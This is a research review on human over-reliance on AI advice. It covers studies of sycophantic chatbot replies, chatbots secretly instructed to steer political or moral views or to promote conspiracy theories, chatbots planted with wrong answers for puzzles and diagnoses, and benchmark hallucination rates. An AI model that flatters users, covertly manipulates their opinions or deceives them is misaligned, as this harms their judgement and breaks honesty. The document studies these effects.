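In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

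None of the experiments had a group that received neutral advice or none. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than flattery making them more sure. The flattery is also easier to call harmful in the imagined dilemmas, where strangers had already judged the person to be at fault. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been right, and some participants may have deserved the support.

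Participants rated the quality of the approving replies 9–15% higher, and those who had received approval from an AI also trusted it more. The reporter who consulted ChatGPT about David asked again because the answer suited her too well, which was unusual.

### Perceived objectivity and flattery

In the experiment that varied the source label, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. The reply had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. The interaction coefficient was 0.72 for feeling in the right (average effect 1.55) and −0.52 for willingness to make amends (average effect −1.04). Participants frequently described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only echoed the user's view.

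One would expect this if people follow one-sided advice because they think it is impartial. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity and did not manipulate it, so participants may have called the adviser objective because they liked its reply.

The coefficients also measure the gap between approval and disapproval, which either kind of reply could have widened. People who thought a critical adviser was objective may have taken its criticism more seriously. If so, perceived objectivity increased the influence of good advice as well as bad.

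The result also held when participants believed that another person had written the reply, as half of the groups in this experiment did. The label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. They did trust the AI less, rating it 1.09 points lower than the supposed human on moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity) and 0.64 lower on quality, although the texts were identical. A warm, human-like tone also made no difference to their judgments, which counts against Sundar's expectation about human-like interfaces.

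### Accurate history with a slant

A chatbot can also be one-sided without flattering anyone. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote one version without political instructions, one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. All the GPT-4o versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

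Opinions averaged 3.47 after the Wikipedia text and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default version, a small difference (d = 0.14). The liberal framing raised the average to 3.67 and the conservative one lowered it to 3.36. The facts in the default version were accurate, so checking them would not have revealed its slant, which came from emphasis and tone.

The effect of the default version is fragile. It was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. Karell, the senior author, said in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. He attributed the result to the choice of unfamiliar events and expected that texts about the September 11 attacks would not have changed anyone's views. The experiment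 shows that GPT-4o's account left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but not which account was closer to neutral. Because it compared texts rather than beliefs about their authors, it also can't show whether readers would have resisted the default version if they had suspected a slant.

### Chatbots with instructions to take sides

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Participants were not told about the political slant. They asked the chatbot about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They also played a mayor dividing money between four public services, and could revise their budget after hearing the chatbot's view.

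Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasive techniques the three versions used in the budget conversations. The slanted versions stressed different considerations, such as security in the conservative one.

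Only 54% of the people who talked to a slanted version recognised that it was biased, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't recognise it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, by contrast, a warning about partisan bias reduced ChatGPT's influence by about a quarter. Fisher and colleagues could easily have missed a reduction of that size, because only about 100 people in their study noticed the bias, and they were spread over several conditions. The study also asked about bias after the conversations, and people who noticed the slant only at the end couldn't have argued with it earlier.

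Even the neutral version influenced people's political opinions. It declined to take a position on 76% of the items in a standard political questionnaire, but on topics that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction.

Users' ratings of a chatbot are a poor guide to whether it is steering them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and other scenarios with a control chatbot. The first chatbot shifted their judgments in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Yet participants rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing, and did not realise that one was trying to persuade them. The effects were very large for such short conversations (d between 0.74 and 1.58), but a sample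 this small can exaggerate them.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and came away from it with greater trust in AI. A later correction undid that chatbot's effect.

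*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that participants in a debate about public spending often treated a slanted chatbot as a "neutral aide". Moderates tended to shift toward the chatbot's position, while people with strong views were more likely to resist, and some of them hardened their position.

A biased assistant can also be useful if it keeps people alert. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports experiments in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of different versions of GPT-4o. People performed better with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one, especially when its views opposed their own, but they underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. The proposed explanation is that a neutral assistant makes people think less for themselves. If so, seeing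 an assistant as impartial can do harm even when it is impartial. But the partisan assistants also wrote different things, which may have been more stimulating regardless of whether people thought the assistants were neutral.

### Learning a machine's bias

Most of these experiments compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people adopt a machine's bias more readily than a person's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this with a visual task. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

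New participants then gave their own answer to each set, saw the program's answer and could switch. Over 300 rounds, their first answers drifted towards the program's bias, and in the last block 61% were "more sad". Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no significant drift. But the program was also more biased than the people were, so Glickman and Sharot added two groups that they misled about where the answers came from.

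| True source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the source disagreed | Rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 |

Believing that the answers came from an AI doubled or nearly tripled the rate of switching. This belief had a weaker effect on participants' own later answers. Their bias grew faster when the answers were labeled as coming from an AI, but the label had no significant average effect, while the true source of the answers did.

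The AI label mattered a great deal in the face task but did not affect judgments in the flattery experiment, perhaps because participants there had more information to judge by. The face task gave participants a verdict without reasons, so they knew little about it except its source. The replies in the flattery experiment discussed a quarrel and contained arguments, which people can weigh regardless of who wrote them.

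Impartiality probably doesn't explain the label's effect, just as it probably didn't when people guessed a stranger's weight. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants thought the AI was better at the task, and point out that it can be rational to learn from a source that seems better.

They also found that people notice the influence of a biased algorithm less than that of an accurate one. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working with several algorithms in turn. One algorithm was always correct and another overestimated by 25 percentage points on average. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased one raised their estimates by about two points, a small part of its own bias. Relative to where people had started, the two effects were equally large, but participants believed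 that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

The same researchers tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. The share hardly changed in a group that saw abstract patterns instead. No group saw similarly skewed pictures from a human source, so the effect may have nothing to do with beliefs about AI.

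### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers made sure participants saw the slanted material. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

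Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

The overall effect was small largely because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to prompt talk about the economy. But even among people who did receive the covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained discussion. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the influence was building up, which counts against the possibility Karell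 raised in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that modest effects could compound in people who consult chatbots often.

The bias ratings fit poorly with the idea that people follow AI because it seems impartial. Participants rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased than one that chatted about autumn (by 1.28 standard deviations), yet it changed their minds. They rated the covert assistant as only slightly more biased than the unmodified one (by 0.12), and it had almost no effect on their views. A chatbot can therefore persuade people who see that it is taking a side. It might have persuaded them even more if it had seemed neutral, but Velez and colleagues did not vary apparent neutrality separately from the amount of argument.

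A smaller test within the same project shows that a hidden slant has more effect when the user is already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the assistant, which gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

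The main result may overstate what a company could achieve, because few Americans have firm views on basic income, which should have made persuasion easier. It may also understate it, because the researchers deliberately kept the assistant restrained and did not train it to be more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study. The result also provides little evidence about flattery. A chatbot can convey a political message only when a suitable subject comes up, but it can side with users whenever they describe something they have done.

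## Experiments in which the chatbot gives wrong answers

Experiments with planted errors test the last of the three claims, that deferring to AI leads people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They suit this claim because a wrong answer to a puzzle is easy to judge, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a slanted history or a flattering reply has harmed anybody.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

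*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily and the right one takes some thought. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

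In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants were free to ignore the chatbot.

Participants with the chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of about 14 points (Shaw and Nave give 15).

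The figure of 79.8% overstates how far the chatbot changed people's minds. The planted errors were the answers people tend to give unaided, so someone who had already settled on that answer before asking the chatbot would count as following it. Participants consulted the chatbot and accepted its error on about 42% of the puzzles with wrong advice (0.528 × 0.798), yet their score on those puzzles was only 14 points lower than that of people working alone. So in roughly one in three cases where participants accepted an error, they would otherwise have answered correctly. In the other cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway, although checking the answer might have helped them correct it.

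Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, some five points more than people working alone. The chatbot therefore raised confidence about twice as much as it raised accuracy.

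### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 participants, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They accepted wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). The time limit lowered performance by making it harder for people to find the right answer themselves. On the one puzzle that everybody did without the chatbot, 32.6% of people with the time limit answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of people with unlimited time.

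In the third experiment, 450 people did the puzzles online. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each group solved.

| Puzzles solved | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone (one puzzle each) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
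| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. But compared with working alone, wrong advice still lowered their scores by 19 points, against 12 points for people without pay or feedback. The difference between these two losses could be due to chance, or people who were trying harder may have had more right answers to lose.

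The same people got both pay and feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. Feedback exposes a chatbot's errors, as the practice rounds exposed the forecasting model's errors in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Here, people who could see that the chatbot had been wrong still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave also pooled the three experiments with a small additional online sample. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time, overruled it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. With pay and feedback, acceptance fell to 57.9% and successful overruling rose to 37.1%. Under time pressure, successful overruling fell to 6.2% and unsuccessful overruling rose to 13.8%. Some of the unsuccessful cases were presumably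 timeouts, which the researchers counted as wrong answers.

Trust in AI strongly predicted whether participants accepted the chatbot's errors. In the pooled data, an increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of accepting an error, rather than successfully overruling it, by 4.4. The same increase in fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute reasoning test, cut those odds by 63%. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were also less likely to accept errors. However, participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had relied on the chatbot throughout.

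The researchers did not measure perceived impartiality. They call AI "nonpartisan" and "emotion-neutral" in a table comparing human and artificial reasoning, but did not ask whether participants agreed.

### Film details and "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how having a chatbot available affects whether people decline to answer when they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

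The researchers chose details too minor for people to discuss much online, so a language model trained mostly on online text is likely to make up answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got questions about them wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the same model. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the chatbot and 3% with it.

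The other three experiments added a payment rule under which some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In one, participants also rated their confidence after each question. In another, they saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. In the last, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

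| Experiment | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ratings (812 people) | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment reminders (843 people) | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice (853 people) | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
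| | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right. The wrong advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers that people would have given by themselves, as well as some admissions that they didn't know.

Payment had a modest effect. Participants asked for advice less often when they were paid, for example on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders. Payment also raised the share of right answers among people with the chatbot by five to seven percentage points, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without it. Under the payment rule, people with the chatbot in the paid groups of the experiment with reminders would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

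The confidence ratings help explain why paying people for accuracy did so little to bring back "I don't know" answers. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, people can expect to gain by answering if they are more likely than not to be right. Without payment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was about 30 for people without the chatbot and 76 for people with it. With payment, it was 38 and 74. If those ratings roughly correspond to probabilities, most people with the chatbot thought that answering was a good bet. They were wrong about their chances, and they would not have learned this from a larger reward for accuracy.

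### What almost always wrong advice can show

When a chatbot is usually right, people may say "I don't know" less often because they are sensibly relying on it for correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using a chatbot that was almost always wrong. People still gave more answers, even though following the chatbot could not improve their scores.

Deferring to the chatbot harmed participants in this experiment, but that does not show that they were unreasonable to defer. They did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the chatbot would get wrong, and they received no feedback that would have revealed it. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to believe one about a turtle. The experiment therefore leaves open whether deference was a sensible habit that failed here because of how the questions were chosen.

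Having the chatbot give wrong answers makes the experiments considerably less realistic. The researchers also put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right, though all three failed to name the car that a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. If participants had received advice from one of these models, many of the "I don't know" answers they gave up would have become right answers. The researchers point out that nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as often when the advice is usually good. If they do, this would be mostly beneficial.

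Not all of the 18 stored answers were wrong. One described the turtle as green, which the researchers' answer key accepts. Another described the uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". A participant who copied every suggestion might therefore have been right about 11% of the time. The unpaid groups with the chatbot scored close to that, so they may have got very few answers right on their own.

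Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure perceived impartiality either. They suggest that people may have trusted the AI, that having an answer ready may have made committing to it feel easier, or that fluent prose may have stopped people from noticing their own doubt. They did not design their experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

### When people can check

Outside the laboratory, users can look an answer up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited, and they earned 10 pence for each question they answered correctly.

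Most participants checked either everything or nothing. Using ordinary websites, 82 people looked up all six questions and 63 looked up none. Participants were no more likely to visit such a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more consulted other sources less, and a one-standard-deviation increase in trust roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. More trusting people were also more likely to accept right answers, so whether trust helped depended on how accurate the chatbot was.

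People who checked a larger number of ordinary websites were not more accurate, although people who tended to consult other AI tools were. This is probably partly because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily have confirmed the error. For example, the chatbot wrongly named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person. French Guiana does have the most, but it is a French territory, and the right answer at the time was Suriname.

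One question had a debatable answer. The researchers counted 2009, when France recognised internet access as a basic human right, as correct, and 2000, when Estonia gave it a legal basis, as wrong. They acknowledge that sources disagree and that the answer depends on the wording. A participant who chose 2000 after reading several websites was not relying blindly on the chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw a neutral version, and half saw one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer, though it did not significantly change their accuracy. This result conflicts with Sundar's expectation about human-like interfaces, but it comes from a single comparison that only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.030).

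Participants also rated their trust and described how they had decided whether to believe the chatbot, but the researchers did not ask them about its impartiality. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it", which suggests habit more than a belief in neutrality. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how many participants would have been wrong without one. The participants may also have been unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the tracking extension.

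### Wrong advice to physicians

Professionals might resist errors that mislead the general public, because they know the subject and have more to lose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that tested this in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

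According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large.

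The trial compares bad advice with good advice and has no group that worked without AI. Part of the gap may therefore come from good advice helping one group, rather than bad advice harming the other. The same problem affects a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. In that study, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience gave only limited protection against the wrong suggestions. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

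*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring over-reliance, because it recorded physicians' answers before they saw the advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Access to the system raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

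In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

Physicians who follow an answer because its sources seem to back it are weighing evidence, even if badly, rather than trusting a machine because they think it has no agenda. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the citations more generously, despite instructions to judge them separately. The study also had no group that reconsidered the questions without AI, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the advice.

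Physicians can misuse AI by underusing it as well as by accepting its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. Presumably, the physicians ignored or didn't seek advice that would have helped them. In later trials, physicians with AI did improve.

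The evidence on whether explanations help physicians spot errors is discouraging. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. Physicians often rated those answers poorly, which suggests they noticed something was wrong. However, the confidence intervals for the effect on their diagnoses are too wide to give a precise estimate of its size.

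*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of this research uses written cases. A physician with a real patient can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and has stronger reasons to do so than a study participant, but the physician may also be busier and more tired.

### Court filings and other public failures

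Outside experiments, accepting a chatbot's error can lead to a public failure. Professional training, a duty to check and an easy way to do so were not enough to stop lawyers from citing six non-existent cases in a court brief.

Court cases over invented citations cannot show how common the mistake is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with chatbots. If courts found invented citations in 200 filings in a year, that would be one in ten if lawyers had used chatbots for 2,000 filings, but one in 10,000 if they had used them for two million. The 200 would also leave out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught and deleted. If the number doubled the next year, lawyers might have become more careless, but they might also have used chatbots more, or judges might have started checking more carefully.

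News reports of Grok's mistakes about photographs from Gaza don't show how often people accept a chatbot's errors. Reporters have more reason to write about a false answer that spreads than about a right answer or a user who looked elsewhere. To estimate the rate, a researcher would need a sample of all the answers, including those that caused no trouble.

Court filings are also poor evidence that perceived impartiality causes over-reliance. A lawyer writing a brief wants precedents that support one side, so the chatbot's supposed neutrality is of little use to her. She may accept an invented case because it looks real, because she is short of time or because it is what she was hoping to find.

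### Why people accept the errors

The experiments show that people accept many wrong answers and sometimes do worse as a result than they would have done alone. They provide almost no evidence that perceived impartiality is the reason. Participants in the studies of puzzles, film details and general knowledge were not asked about it, and the studies of physicians mainly measured diagnoses and answers to medical questions. The questions also gave a partisan adviser no reason to disagree with a neutral one about, for example, the price of a ball or the colour of a turtle. Since people readily accepted errors on such questions, a concern for impartiality can't be necessary for over-reliance.

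Expected accuracy explains more of the results. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors. Yazan and colleagues found that the best predictor of disagreeing with a wrong answer was thinking that the question was too hard for the chatbot. An increase of one standard deviation in that rating was associated with about 85% lower odds of agreement. People who gave higher ratings were also more likely to reject right answers, so they were not simply good at spotting errors. These are correlations, and participants gave the ratings after answering, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. But the results fit Bailey and colleagues' finding that signs of an adviser's quality affect how much weight people give to advice.

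A wish to save effort also plays a part. Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned payment, which made people ask for less advice and give more right answers when the chatbot was available. Payment gave them no new information about the chatbot's accuracy or neutrality, so it must have worked mainly by making them more careful. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because most of the chatbot's effect remained, but the stakes were only 10 cents a question, and larger ones might have reduced it further.

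Lack of knowledge makes errors harder to detect. Few people remember what a minor character in a film drives, so they can't check a confident answer against memory. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the inexperienced ones, and people who scored higher on the reasoning test were better at rejecting wrong solutions to puzzles. But feeling knowledgeable may not help. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who called themselves familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's errors about it. Lack of knowledge alone also doesn't explain why people choose a doubtful answer when "I don't know" is available and wrong answers cost money. They must also expect the answer to be right.

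Commentators on chatbots most often attribute over-reliance to fluency, but this explanation has the least direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. The mammogram study suggests that fluent prose isn't necessary for over-reliance, because the radiologists deferred to a suggested rating. To test fluency, researchers would have to present a wrong answer in both polished and halting language without changing its content. The warm chatbot study partly tested style, but it changed friendliness more than fluency.

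Perceived impartiality could add to these effects when a question has opposing sides. General measures of trust may hide its role, since people may trust AI because it seems competent, neutral, or both. The experiment with partisan warnings about ChatGPT suggests that perceived impartiality could have this effect, but it included no planted errors.

These experiments also don't show that people accept errors *because* they come from a machine. None of the studies of puzzles, film details or general knowledge had a group that received the same wrong answers from a person. An AI label did make people switch more often in Glickman and Sharot's face-judging task. But the chatbots in the other studies also gave reasons, which may persuade people whoever offers them, so a confident friend might have misled just as many people about the colour in *Momo*.

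## Error rates of generative systems and what deference to them costs

Shaw and Nave set up the chatbot in their experiments to be wrong on about half of the puzzles. In ordinary use, the harm from accepting a chatbot's errors depends on how often it makes them and how often its users would have been right without it. Both rates vary widely with what people ask.

### One model, several error rates

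On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra and gave its hallucination rate as 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the company changed the figure to 2% that afternoon and had changed it back by the next evening. Less than a week later, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, put the rate at 51% in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). For Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave a rate of 12.2% and Artificial Analysis gave 92%.

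Both tests show a large improvement from one model to the next, but neither measures the chance that a user will get a false answer. OpenAI told Forlini that the results of most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact set-up, which is enough to double or halve a rate of 4%. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had published almost no details of its test, not even the number of questions. The Artificial Analysis test is much better documented, and it shows why a model can't have a single error rate.

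The first reason is that the rate depends on the questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built the original version of the test with an automated system that wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and used the results of models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. For one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place.

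Jackson and colleagues gave the models no search engine or other tools, because they wanted to measure what the models had retained from training. A chatbot that can search should avoid some of these errors, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that a model needs some knowledge to search well. A model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will look up the wrong thing if the user meant the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Searching can also confirm a common mistake, as it probably did for people who looked up which country has the most forest per person.

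The error rate also depends on whether the model may decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues told the models to answer only if confident and said that declining was better than being wrong. A model that has to answer will be wrong on nearly every question it doesn't know. Grading also affects the rate. For example, the right answer to a question about coal coke is 24.8. The graders count "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong, but a stricter test would count both as errors.

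### Accuracy, hallucination rate and index

Jackson and colleagues sort the answers into four groups (right, partly right, wrong and declined) and calculate three measures from them:

accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. It shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. To find the share of all questions that it got wrong, one has to multiply by the share that it failed to get right:

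share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of the questions. It declined or partly answered the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57%.

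According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, and only Fable 5.2 is more accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is below 79%, so it must have been wrong on more than 12% of the questions. If its accuracy were 70%, for example, it would have been wrong on about 18%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. It declined or partly answered nearly all the questions it couldn't get right, so it was wrong on at most 4% of all the questions, whatever its accuracy.

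The table adds some older models. The last column shows how many of a model's answers were wrong, excluding questions it declined or partly answered. This is closest to what a user would experience, since only an answer she receives can mislead her.

| Model and test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (v1) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
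| GPT-5, high setting (v1) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 (v1) | 65% | 64% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1) | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

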